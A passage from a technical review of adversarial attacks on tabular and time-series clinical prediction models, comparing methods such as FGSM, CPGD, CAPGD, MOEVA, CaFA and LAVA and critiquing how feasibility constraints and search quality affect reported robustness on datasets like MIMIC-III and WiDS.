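Deviation, measured here by Mahalanobis distance, can detect an unusual combination of changes even when each change is ordinary on its own. Suppose standardised creatinine and urea have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03, whereas raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives 4.47. The Euclidean distance is 1.41 in both cases.

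Two of the five datasets in the study by He and colleagues are medical. One has eight features for 768 people with or without diabetes, and the other has 30 features for 569 breast cancer cases. The researchers attacked three kinds of model. Their results for logistic regression include the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that flips the prediction.

| Dataset | Attack | Features changed | Euclidean length | Sensitivity |
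|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 7.4 of 8 | 0.78 | 1.69 |
| Diabetes | Carlini–Wagner | 8.0 of 8 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Diabetes | DeepFool | 7.4 of 8 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Diabetes | LowProFool | 7.4 of 8 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Breast cancer | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.0 of 30 | 1.53 | 1.99 |
| Breast cancer | Carlini–Wagner | 29.8 of 30 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Breast cancer | DeepFool | 30.0 of 30 | 1.70 | 1.86 |
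| Breast cancer | LowProFool | 30.0 of 30 | 1.30 | 1.33 |

Every attack changed nearly every feature, as an image attack changes nearly every pixel. The printed formula for sensitivity sums over features, but the published values are too small to be sums and look like averages. If they are averages, FGSM moved a typical feature by 1.7 to 2 standard deviations, far more than a budget based on measurement error would allow. He and colleagues conclude that FGSM and PGD are more conspicuous than attacks that search for a minimal change. Part of that difference comes from the chosen budget, because FGSM applies the full 0.3 even to patients for whom a much smaller change would be enough.

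The published deviation scores are not usable as evidence. The score for FGSM on the diabetes data is 0.14, but a change of 0.3 in one feature gives a Mahalanobis distance of at least 0.3 if the features are standardised, and at least 0.6 if they run from 0 to 1. The code may have used the covariance matrix without inverting it. In the creatinine and urea example, that mistake would reverse the order of the scores, giving 1.95 for the natural change and 0.45 for the odd one. *TabAttackBench* prints the same formula and adds a threshold for outliers, but only one of its eleven datasets, breast cancer, is medical.

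Averages can also hide large changes in the features that matter most. He et al. show how three attacks changed the record of a 24-year-old whom the model had correctly classified as not having diabetes. The glucose values are levels two hours into a glucose tolerance test.

| Record | Glucose (mg/dL) | BMI | Insulin (mIU/L) | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 30.2 | 71 | 24 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 136 | 43.2 | 69 | 24.3 |
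| DeepFool | 160 | 49.0 | 51 | 32.7 |
| LowProFool | 199 | 67.1 | 31 | 41.7 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack made the smallest changes on average, yet it moved this person's BMI from the border of obesity to severe obesity. Glucose and BMI have the most weight in the model, so the smallest changes that alter its prediction make the person look more like someone with diabetes.

### Whether the true outcome survives the change

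If the LowProFool record described a real person, a prediction of diabetes would be reasonable, because a glucose of 199 is one unit below the level that indicates diabetes and a BMI of 67 is extreme. The prediction counts as an error in the experiment because the original person did not have the disease.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions of a successful attack by what the new prediction is compared with.

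| Definition | The new prediction differs from |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | The model's original prediction |
| Corrupted instance | The true label of the original input |
| Error region | The true label of the altered input |

The second definition is the usual condition, f(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the original patient's label. All three definitions agree if the model classified the original input correctly and nearby inputs have the same true label, an assumption that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. They prefer the third definition because only it guarantees that the model is wrong about the altered input. But *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually cannot measure this because they have no true labels for altered inputs.

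For the diabetes data, He and colleagues used the second definition, so their success rates include patients whom the model had misclassified before the attack. Logistic regression classified about 77% of patients correctly. An attack that flipped every prediction would correct the other 23%, so it would score only 77%, while an attack that flipped nothing would score 23%. The reported rates of 75% to 78% therefore suggest that the attacks flipped nearly every prediction, rather than only three quarters of them. On a linear support vector classifier of similar accuracy, the Carlini–Wagner attack scored 26%, almost all of which could be errors the model made before the attack.

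Truth proximity is a reasonable assumption for a faint change to an X-ray, but in tabular data a change with a small norm does not guarantee it. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature differs, yet the bank may now be right to refuse the loan. Of the 53 studies in their review, 44 considered whether the altered records were feasible, but only six considered whether the records kept their meaning.

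For patient records, the answer depends on whether the altered record contains a false entry or describes a different patient. In an invented example, a patient with a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L died in hospital. The model correctly predicted death from the original record, but it predicted survival for each of the altered records below.

| Altered record | What happened | True outcome | Prediction of survival |
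|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate 2.0 | Someone typed the wrong number | Death, as before | Wrong |
| Lactate 3.9 | The analyser gave a slightly different reading of the same blood | Death, as before | Wrong |
| Lactate 2.0 | The patient really was less ill | Unknown, but death is less likely | Possibly right |
| Creatinine higher | The patient's kidneys really were worse | Unknown, but death is probably more likely | Probably wrong |

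In the first row, the prediction is wrong about the patient, but it may be a reasonable output for the number the model received. A model whose prediction did not change when lactate halved would also miss real improvements. The second row is stronger evidence of a fault in the model, because the difference carries almost no medical information. A budget based on measurement error is most useful in this second case, because it keeps the altered record close enough to the original for truth proximity to be plausible.

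The third row describes a changed patient, for whom the original label no longer applies. Researchers also use such altered records as counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the model to make a different prediction. The fourth row resembles the attack by Sun and colleagues, in which higher creatinine helped change the prediction from death to survival. If the rise were a false entry, the new prediction would be wrong because the patient still died. If the rise were real, the predicted risk would probably have moved in the wrong direction, but the attack also changed other values, and the combined effect of all the changes on the patient is uncertain.

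These models predict probabilities, so a changed prediction can also be partly right. Suppose a real rise in lactate increases a patient's risk of death from 20% to 35%, but the model's estimate rises from 20% to 60%. If the alert threshold is 30%, the new alert is correct, but the estimate is 25 percentage points too high. A test that counts only flipped predictions would record this as a successful attack if the patient survived. To measure the error, researchers would need to know how often real patients with similar records die, which they can't find out if the altered record resembles no real patient's.

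## Keeping a perturbed record possible

A gradient step treats every column as a number that can move freely. It can therefore produce a patient whose diastolic pressure is above the systolic, or whose body mass index does not match the recorded weight. No real patient has such a record, and hospital software could reject it before it reached the model. To rule these records out, the definition of an adversarial example needs a third condition:

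‖δ‖ ≤ ε,  f(x + δ) ≠ y  and  x + δ obeys Ω

Here Ω is the list of rules that every feasible record obeys.

### Kinds of constraint

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a small language for writing the rules a possible record must satisfy. A rule can compare two expressions, require a value to belong to a set, or join other rules with "and" or "or". Expressions can contain constants, features, a feature's original value and the four arithmetic operations. The language can express most of the rules a clinical record needs.

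| Kind | Clinical example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | Age | age = original age |
| Bound | Oxygen saturation | 0 ≤ saturation ≤ 100 |
| Whole number | Earlier admissions | admissions is 0, 1, 2, … |
| One-hot category | Admission type | each column is 0 or 1, and the columns add up to 1 |
| Ordered pair | Blood pressure | diastolic < systolic |
| Derived field | Body mass index | BMI = weight / height² |
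| Filled-in value | Lactate that nobody measured | measured = 1, or lactate = fill value |

Setting bounds requires medical judgement. A common shortcut is to use the lowest and highest values in the training data, but in MIMIC-III that would allow a sodium of 1.21 mmol/L.

Filled-in values are easy to overlook. Doctors order blood tests irregularly, so developers fill the gaps, often with the median or the patient's last result. An attack that moves a filled-in lactate from 2.0 to 2.3 changes the result of a test that nobody ran. If a laboratory measured lactate only at hour 6 and the software copied the result forward to hour 20, those fifteen hourly entries are one measurement and must change together. An attacker could also invent a test, but would then have to change the column that records whether a result exists.

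### 714 columns from 17 measurements

It is hard to keep a perturbed record possible for the linear models that Harutyunyan and colleagues built for MIMIC-III, because almost every one of the 714 input columns limits the values that others can take. The columns summarise 17 variables by six statistics (minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skewness and number of measurements), each computed over seven time windows: the whole series and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%.

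In each window, the mean must lie between the minimum and the maximum, which alone gives 238 inequalities. The standard deviation cannot exceed half the distance between the minimum and the maximum. The windows also overlap, so the maximum of the last 10% cannot be higher than the maximum of the last 25%.

Suppose a patient's heart rate in the last window had a minimum of 88, a mean of 90 and a maximum of 92 beats per minute. If each of these columns has a standard deviation of 20, a budget of ε = 0.1 allows a change of 2 beats. Suppose the loss rises by 0.02 for each beat added to the minimum and by 0.03 for each beat added to the mean, and falls by 0.04 for each beat added to the maximum. A sign step then raises the minimum and the mean by 2 beats and lowers the maximum by 2. The mean becomes 92 and the maximum 90, which is impossible because a mean cannot exceed the maximum.

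The alternative is to perturb the three readings and recompute the columns. By the chain rule, a reading's slope is the sum of each column's slope times the reading's effect on that column. A change in any reading moves the mean by a third as much, while only the lowest reading affects the minimum and only the highest affects the maximum. The slopes are therefore +0.03 for the lowest reading, +0.01 for the middle one and −0.03 for the highest. A sign step of 2 beats changes the readings to 90, 92 and 90.

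| | Minimum | Mean | Maximum | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88 | 90 | 92 | |
| Sign step on the columns | 90 | 92 | 90 | 0.18 |
| Sign step on the readings | 90 | 90.7 | 92 | 0.06 |
| Best change to the readings | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.12 |

The single step on the readings does poorly because the middle reading becomes the new maximum. Shorter steps can do better because the attack recomputes the gradient after each one and can account for the new maximum. Even the best change to the readings has only two thirds of the effect that the impossible record seemed to have.

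Violations are most likely in short windows and in stable patients, where the readings are close together. If the whole series had a mean of 92 and a maximum of 120, the same step on the columns would leave the mean below the maximum.

Changing the readings does not change how many there are, so the attack must also leave the measurement counts fixed. These counts fill 119 of the earlier example model's 714 columns. In that example, a sign step with ε = 0.1 changed the logit by 3.57. Holding the counts fixed reduces that change to 2.98, before any other rule applies.

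Simonetto and colleagues call attacks on the underlying object "problem-space" attacks. These produce feasible examples by construction, but someone has to define the permitted changes for each field. This is fairly easy for a series of measurements, because the code that computes the columns already exists. The readings still need rules, such as keeping diastolic pressure below systolic pressure at each time point.

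Researchers often have only the finished table. The breast cancer data in *TabAttackBench* have a similar structure to the 714 columns. They give the average, standard error and "worst" value of ten properties of cell nuclei, including radius, perimeter and area. Radius largely determines perimeter and area, and the average cannot exceed the worst value. *TabAttackBench* attacked these records without enforcing any such relation. Even with Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, the two attacks that search for small changes, 67% to 93% of the altered records counted as statistical outliers, depending on the model. *TabAttackBench* does not give the share of outliers among unaltered patients, so some of these records may have been outliers before the attack.

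### Masking, clipping and rounding

The simplest repairs treat each feature separately. Masking sets the input gradient to zero for features that the attacker cannot change. Clipping resets any value outside its permitted range to the nearest limit. Together they enforce fixed features and bounds exactly, with almost no extra computation, but they cannot keep two features consistent with each other.

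Rounding restores valid counts and categories, but it can also undo the perturbation. Suppose a patient has had two earlier admissions, each admission adds 0.5 to the logit, and the prediction flips if the logit rises by 0.15. Moving the count to 2.4 adds 0.2 and flips the prediction. Rounding back to 2 removes the effect, while rounding up to 3 may exceed the perturbation budget.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured this loss on a network-intrusion classifier made of decision trees. They ran HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that sees only the predicted class, on 1,000 records. Without repair, the attack changed 81.8% of the predictions, but some category columns, which should hold 0 or 1, reached values as high as 247,739. When they rounded the columns that should hold whole numbers and kept only the highest category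 in each group, the rate fell to 42.9%. The same repair reduced the success rate of another attack, Boundary Attack, from 68.8% to 9.4%.

Those lower rates don't show that the classifier was robust. A2PM, an attack that chooses among valid categories from the start, changed 89.2% of the classifier's predictions. Some of A2PM's category changes may describe a different kind of traffic, in which case the new prediction could be right.

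Rounding during the attack lets later steps respond to its effects. But if each step moves a count by less than 0.5, rounding undoes every step and the count never changes. The code can avoid this by keeping the unrounded value between steps.

### A penalty for broken rules

Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), one of two attacks that Simonetto and colleagues proposed in 2021, builds a penalty for each rule into the loss. The penalty is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

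| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | a − b if positive, otherwise 0 |
| a = b | Absolute difference between a and b |
| a belongs to a set | Distance from a to the nearest member |
| Rule A and rule B | Sum of the two penalties |
| Rule A or rule B | Smaller of the two penalties |

For example, a diastolic pressure of 85 mmHg with a systolic pressure of 80 has a penalty of 5. For someone who weighs 80 kg and is 1.80 m tall, a recorded BMI of 26.7 has a penalty of 2.0, because the correct value is 24.7.

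CPGD then maximises the loss minus the sum of the penalties. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss minus the penalties, for the features that may change.
2. Take a sign step in that direction.
3. Repair any rule whose penalty is unsuitable for gradients, for instance by resetting a value directly.
4. Project the record back into the perturbation budget.

A penalty has no effect until the record has already broken the rule. Suppose a patient has a systolic pressure of 80 mmHg and a diastolic pressure of 78, and the loss rises by 0.3 for each mmHg added to the diastolic and by 0.5 for each mmHg taken from the systolic. A step of 2 mmHg in each feature swaps the two values, which makes the diastolic pressure impossibly higher than the systolic. The penalty now has a slope of 1 in each feature and outweighs the loss, so the next step swaps the values back. The attack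 alternates between the original record and an impossible one. If the loss had slopes above 1, the penalty would be too weak and the record would stay impossible.

Simonetto and colleagues tested CPGD on neural networks that predicted loan defaults and detected botnet traffic, which comes from computers an attacker controls. In the loan data, the amount, interest rate and term determine the monthly payment, much as height and weight determine BMI. The traffic data, CTU-13, have 756 features and 360 rules that relate them. The table gives the percentage of records for which each attack fooled the model, satisfied the rules, or did both.

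| Attack | Loans: fooled | Loans: obeyed | Loans: both | Traffic: fooled | Traffic: obeyed | Traffic: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, then a solver | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CPGD | 22.0 | 61.7 | 9.9 | 17.6 | 0 | 0 |
| MOEVA | 99.9 | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The solver started from the record PGD produced and searched for nearby values that satisfied the rules. It either found none within the budget or found a record that no longer fooled the model.

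MOEVA, the other attack from the 2021 paper, is a genetic search that needs the model's predicted probabilities but no gradients. It starts with many copies of the original record, which already obeys the rules. In each generation it combines pairs of records, changes some of their features at random, and keeps the records that do best on three goals: a lower probability for the true class, a smaller perturbation and a smaller total penalty. Because it keeps a varied population, a single broken rule does not halt the search. However, it needs many more model evaluations, about 10,000 for each patient with 100 generations of 100 new records.

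### CAPGD and CAA on intensive-care data

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that CPGD's weakness lay in its search. Their version, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), makes three changes:

- It adopts the step-size rules and momentum of Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD, with penalties included in the loss.
- It runs from two starting points, the original record and a random point within the budget.
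- After every step it recomputes each feature that an equality defines, such as BMI, from the other features.

The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) first runs CAPGD, which is fast, and then runs MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed.

One of the four test datasets, WiDS, is medical. It covers 91,713 intensive-care patients, 8.6% of whom died, and has 186 features and 30 linear rules. The researchers attacked only the records of patients who died and whose death the model had predicted. Robust accuracy is therefore the share of patients who died whom the model still flags after the attack, and accuracy before the attack is the model's sensitivity. An attack that produced an impossible record counted as a failure.

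The five models are all neural networks designed for tables. The table gives the percentage of dying patients that each one flagged.

| Model | Original | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| RLN | 77.5 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| VIME | 72.3 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 50.3 |
| STG | 77.6 | 77.5 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 |
| TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |

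TabNet had the highest sensitivity on unaltered records and the lowest under attack, so a hospital that chose among these models by the first measure would have picked the one most vulnerable to attack. CAPGD did more damage than the genetic search on all five models and took 2 to 5 seconds, while the genetic search took 48 to 77.

CPGD's settings gave it little chance to succeed, so it looks harmless by comparison. Its first step has length 0.1ε, and with the ten steps used here, the printed schedule makes each later step a tenth as long as the one before. If the steps have their stated lengths, CPGD could move a record by at most about 0.11ε, or a ninth of its budget.

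Tests that removed one part of CAPGD at a time support the same conclusion. For TabNet on the intensive-care data, robust accuracy rose from 10.2% to 42.3% without the adaptive step size, to 20.7% without the start at the original record and to 17.5% without the random start. Removing the repair after each step made no difference. The 30 intensive-care rules are probably inequalities, which this kind of repair does not address. On the loan data, where an equality fixes the monthly payment, removing the repair raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4%.

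The budget was an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. If the features run from 0 to 1, as in the 2021 paper, the attack could move one measurement by half its range, or all 186 features by 3.7% of their ranges. This budget is large for a measurement error but too small to switch a diagnosis flag from 0 to 1, which takes a change of length 1, or to change a one-hot category, which takes 1.41. The attacks would then have worked only by changing numerical values.

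At half that budget, CAA lowered TabNet's robust accuracy to 29.4%, while the other four models kept 61% to 70%. TabNet's robust accuracy fell to 1.9% at a budget of 1.0 but rose to 5.2% at 5.0, which is another failure of the search.

### When the gradient attack changes nothing

On the botnet traffic data, CAPGD did not flip a single prediction with a feasible record.

| Model | Original | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
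|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Testing with only the gradient attack would have put TabNet's robust accuracy at 96%, although feasible records could fool the model every time. More gradient steps did not strengthen the attack. With 200 generations of genetic search, the accuracy of RLN and VIME fell below 40%, and with 1,000 it fell to zero. TabTransformer and STG kept their original accuracy even after 1,000 generations.

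The 2021 results on the same data suggest that the difficulty lies in the rules, since plain PGD fooled that paper's network on every traffic record but never produced a record that satisfied them. With 360 rules linking the features, almost any sign step breaks at least one, and the penalties then push the record in many directions at once. Clinical tables with many totals and summaries, such as the one with 714 columns, could cause the same problem.

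### Learning the rules and projecting with a logic solver

Writing 360 rules by hand takes expert time. CaFA, the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, instead learns its rules from the training records. The rules are denial constraints, which list facts that cannot all be true at once. A clinical example would be that no patient is both male and pregnant. Each learned rule may fail for up to 1% of the pairs of training records, so one typing error does not eliminate a useful rule. Ben-Tov and colleagues kept about 5,000 rules for each dataset.

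The attack then has two main stages. The first, TabPGD, is a version of PGD that rounds whole-number features as it goes. For categorical features, it adds up the gradients from all steps so far and picks the category with the largest total, because a single short step can never move a category's value from 0 to 1.

The second stage gives the altered record to Z3, a logic solver that finds values satisfying a set of rules or proves that none exist. Z3 does not take the model into account, so any value it changes may undo the attack. CaFA therefore holds most features at their attacked values and lets the solver change only a few, starting with those that the rules restrict least. A binary search finds the smallest number of free features that works, up to half of all features.

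The table gives the results for a standard neural network, as percentages of the test records.

| Data | Fooled before solver | Fooled and feasible before | Fooled after solver | Fooled and feasible after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 99.8 | 19.3 | 78.5 | 67.0 |
| Bank marketing | 77.1 | 9.9 | 54.5 | 28.4 |
| Income | 86.6 | 16.3 | 72.6 | 32.5 |

The solver undid some successes but made many more of the remaining ones feasible. It helped plain PGD much less. PGD's feasible success rate after projection was 2.3% on phishing, 14.1% on bank marketing and 8.5% on income. Its records broke more rules before projection, so the solver had more to change. MOEVA with the same rules reached 43.5%, 8.8% and 20.5%.

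Learned rules reject some real records and miss some impossible ones. Between 5% and 15% of real test records broke at least one learned rule. In hospital data, such records would include those of patients with rare diseases, whose unusual values are real. When Ben-Tov and colleagues deliberately broke known rules in the bank data, the learned rules caught 75% of the violations.

Ben-Tov and colleagues got a similar result when they tried to rebuild 11 real phishing websites to match the altered records. At best, about 55% of the sites evaded detection, and the learned rules did no better than changing as few features as possible. A researcher who cannot write a full set of rules for patient records could start by minimizing the number of changed features.

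### Do constraints make models robust?

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* that models are naturally harder to attack when their data must follow rules. In network-intrusion and phishing data, they found that up to 82% of adversarial examples broke the rules. Enforcing the rules raised the models' accuracy under attack by up to 34%. To learn the rules, they started with every possible rule of a certain form and deleted any that a training record broke. They kept the rules as permissive as possible so that the test would favour the attacker.

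Feasibility rules only remove records from the permitted set, so the best feasible attack cannot do more damage than the best unrestricted one. It is unclear how much less damage it does. Experiments tend to overstate the difference, because they count any feasible adversarial example that the attack fails to find as protection.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this objection by applying rules of the same kind to phishing data. Sheatsley and colleagues had reported that at most 60% of attacks succeeded. In the newer tests, PGD with better settings reached 67.1%, and CaFA reached 87.6%. Each group trained its own networks, so these figures are not exactly comparable. But Ben-Tov and colleagues also reconstructed the earlier PGD attack, and it succeeded only 32.4% of the time. Measured success under the same rules therefore depended heavily on the search.

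Rules may still offer some protection. The permissive rules caught only 7.9% of deliberate violations in the bank data, so they left an attacker a lot of freedom. CaFA succeeded on 87.8% of the bank records under these rules, compared with about 28% under the stricter denial constraints. Some of that drop is probably real protection and some may be due to a harder search, but the two success rates aren't enough to separate these effects.

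The medical results mostly support the objection. On the intensive-care data, CPGD and CAPGD used the same 30 rules, models and budget, but TabNet's robust accuracy was 76.0% under CPGD and 10.2% under CAPGD. A search can also fail without any rules. On the breast cancer data, He and colleagues found that the success rate of one repeated-step attack on a transformer fell from about 35% to almost zero as the budget grew. Using more, smaller steps removed the decline.

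Robustness scores can mislead in the same way. Silva and colleagues rate robustness from 0 to 100 and give little weight to unrealistic records. In the worst case, their intrusion classifier scored 73 against attacks designed for other kinds of data and 13 against attacks that respected the table's structure. The first score was high because unrealistic attacks were discounted, and they warn that a user could mistake it for robustness.

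TabTransformer and STG withstood 1,000 generations of search on the traffic data, which is the strongest evidence for real protection. It is not proof, because RLN had also looked robust at 100 generations.

For intensive care, the question remains open because Simonetto and colleagues did not report the same attacks without the 30 rules. Thirty linear rules are also few for 186 features. They are unlikely to stop an attack from raising creatinine while lowering urea, a combination that few real patients have. A fuller list of rules would tend to raise the robust accuracies in the intensive-care table, and a better search would lower them.

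## Experiments on intensive-care time series and coded histories

Attacks on hospital data have mostly targeted either hourly intensive-care measurements, which an attack can move slightly up or down, or longer histories of diagnosis and drug codes, which an attack can only add, delete or swap. Success rates range from about one patient in ten to nearly all patients, probably in large part because of differences in what each attack was allowed to change.

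### The first attack on MIMIC-III series

Sun and colleagues prepared 37,559 series of 19 measurements over 48 hours, 11.1% of them from patients who died. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the hours in order and carries a summary forward. They left out most of the survivors so that the training data had equal numbers of deaths and survivals.

Their attack combines the logit margin with an ℓ1 penalty. Each iteration takes a step of α times the raw gradient and then applies soft thresholding to the total change in each entry:

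δᵢ ← sign(δᵢ) · max(|δᵢ| − λ, 0)

Thresholding erases any change smaller than λ and shrinks the others by λ. Suppose α is 0.1, λ is 0.02, and three entries have slopes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first step moves them by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and thresholding reduces these changes to 0.04, 0.01 and 0. If the slopes stay the same, the changes after four iterations are 0.16, 0.04 and 0. The third entry never changes because thresholding erases its 0.01 every time. An entry can begin to change only if its slope exceeds λ/α, so a larger λ confines the attack to fewer entries.

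Sun and colleagues ran the attack with several values of λ and kept the altered record with the lowest score

√(M² + 2P²)

where M is the largest change to any entry and P is the share of entries changed. A record with 3% of its entries changed by up to 0.15 scores 0.16. One with 20% changed by up to 0.06 scores 0.29, and one with 1% changed by up to 0.40 scores 0.40. The score therefore favours a compromise between many small changes and a few large ones.

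The attack flipped more than half of the predicted survivors to predicted death by changing about 27 of the 912 entries (about 3%), each by less than 0.15 of its range.

The range is narrower than in the raw MIMIC-III data because the researchers had replaced every value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the data. For a normally distributed measurement, the remaining range is about 5.4 standard deviations, so 0.15 of it is about 0.8 of a standard deviation. With the standard deviations that Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez report, the largest change would be about 4.3 mmol/L for sodium and 0.57 mmol/L for potassium. These are close to the reference change values of 3.9 and 0.64 mmol/L, the smallest differences that would suggest a real change in the patient. A single altered result could pass as ordinary variation, but 27 altered results that all push the prediction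 the same way would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR*, repeated the attack on the same processed data using their own LSTM. Among the predictions the attack flipped, the largest change to any entry averaged 0.14, close to the original result.

### Sensitive measurements and hours

Sun and colleagues gave each combination of measurement and hour a susceptibility score to find out which entries the network was most sensitive to. The score is the largest change the attack made to that entry in any patient, multiplied by the share of patients in whom it changed the entry at all. Adding up the scores over the 48 hours gives a total for each measurement.

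| Rank | Survival to death | Score | Death to survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium | 0.64 | Creatinine | 1.95 |
| 2 | Arterial carbon dioxide | 0.61 | Sodium | 1.48 |
| 3 | Bicarbonate | 0.57 | Lactate | 0.72 |
| 4 | Glucose | 0.51 | Bicarbonate | 0.56 |
| 5 | Creatinine | 0.46 | pH | 0.54 |
| 19 | Diastolic pressure | 0.04 | Temperature | 0.04 |

The ranking depends on the direction of the attack. Lactate ranks third when the attack changes the prediction from death to survival, but sixteenth, with a score of 0.08, when it does the opposite.

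One unusual patient can greatly raise these scores. Suppose the attack changed sodium at hour 48 in a fifth of patients, by 0.02 in nearly all of them but by 0.30 in one. The score would be 0.06, compared with 0.004 without that patient. The rankings were similar across five splits of the data, so outliers probably do not explain all of the pattern.

Most changes were in the last few hours. An LSTM gradually loses information about earlier values, so recent ones have more influence on its output. The data may also contribute. Sun and colleagues aligned the series by their most recent hour and cut off the beginning of long ones. If the series run to the end of the stay, the final hours come just before death or discharge, when the two groups differ most.

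Respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and sodium did not follow this pattern and were more sensitive earlier in the series. In two patients whom Sun and colleagues examined closely, higher sodium several hours before the prediction pushed the network towards predicting survival, but higher sodium in the last hour pushed it towards predicting death. The network may have learned to associate rising sodium with death, which a table of single values would not show. *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records via Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) followed up this idea on MIMIC-III with an attack that uses the order of events and looks for sensitive patterns over time.

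### Why predicted deaths were harder to flip

Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that turning a predicted death into a predicted survival took larger changes to the input than the reverse. In a hospital, suppressing a justified alert would therefore be harder than causing a false alarm.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to class imbalance. They think a network trained on few deaths has high confidence in the deaths it does predict, so an attack needs a larger perturbation to change those predictions. Class imbalance cannot explain the original result, because Sun and colleagues trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivals.

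Balanced training may explain this asymmetry. The full data had about eight survivors for every death. In logistic regression, training on equal numbers of each raises every patient's logit for death by about log 8, or 2.1, and a neural network should behave similarly. This moves predicted deaths further from the 50% threshold and predicted survivals closer to it. A predicted risk of 50% from such a model corresponds to a real risk of about 11%. If a hospital corrected the probabilities but kept the threshold at 50%, predicted deaths would become easier to flip. The asymmetry may therefore depend as much on the choice of threshold as on what the network learned about illness.

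### Changing values that nobody measured

Many of the 912 entries are not measurements. Sun and colleagues filled each gap with the patient's own average for that measurement and padded short series at the front with a marker value. The median series was only 32 hours long, so it has 16 hours of padding, which is 304 entries, or a third of the record. Razmi, Lou and colleagues (2023), who used the same processed data in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*, point out that many entries in such records are zero or imputed and carry little information.

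Suppose a laboratory measured creatinine twice in 32 hours, with results of 1.0 and 1.4 mg/dL, and the other 30 hourly entries were filled in with the average, 1.2. If someone mistypes the second result as 1.6, the average becomes 1.3, so that result and all 30 imputed entries change. The attack, by contrast, can raise a single imputed entry from 1.2 to 1.6 while leaving the two real results alone, which no charting error could produce.

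The ℓ1 penalty therefore favours changing few entries, which is not the same as making few mistakes. A realistic attack would have to change the original results and recompute the other entries from them, as with columns that summarise a series. The cleaning rules might then remove the largest altered values before they reached the network.

If the network skips the padded hours, which contain only the marker, their gradient is zero and the attack does not change them. The figure of 3% then understates how much of the real record changed, because its denominator includes the padding. For a 32-hour series, 27 entries are 4.4% of the 608 that belong to the stay. If the network instead processes the marker as a number, the attack could alter hours before the patient's data began. Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the changed entries were measured, imputed or padded.

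### Using gradients to choose diagnosis codes

In a coded history, each visit has a list of diagnoses, and the model represents each possible code as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. No small step exists between the two, but the gradient can still indicate which switches to try. If gⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to code j, and xⱼ is its current value, the estimated rise in the loss from switching it is

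(1 − 2xⱼ) · gⱼ

The first factor is +1 if the code is absent, in which case the attack would add it, and −1 if it is present, in which case the attack would delete it. Here is an invented example for a patient who later developed heart failure, as the model had predicted.

| Code | Present? | Gradient | Estimated rise in loss if switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | Yes | −0.9 | +0.9 |
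| High blood pressure | Yes | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Migraine | No | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Cardiomyopathy | No | −1.4 | −1.4 |

Deleting the atrial fibrillation code looks best. Cardiomyopathy has the steepest gradient, but the patient does not have that code, and adding it would raise the model's predicted probability of the correct answer. As with HotFlip's character swaps, these effects are only estimates, because a linear approximation may be inaccurate for a change as large as a switch between 0 and 1.

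*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* introduced an attack of this type, called LAVA. It chooses a small number of changes that are unlikely to be noticed, using a saliency map, which ranks entries by their influence on the prediction, and the target model's attention, the weights it assigns to parts of its input. RETAIN, a widely used attention model for patient histories, weights first the visits and then the codes within them. After LAVA's attack, the precision–recall area fell to 0.08. This could be above or below chance, depending on how common the outcome was, because a random ranking has an area equal to the share of patients who have the outcome.

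Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, found that LAVA also reduced the accuracy of two other models, both using the RETAIN design. Accuracy fell from 81% to 43% for predicting death in MIMIC-III, and from 73% to 44% for predicting high blood pressure in a Chinese dataset of 110,300 patients with 62 features each.

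### Matching pursuit and the single best code

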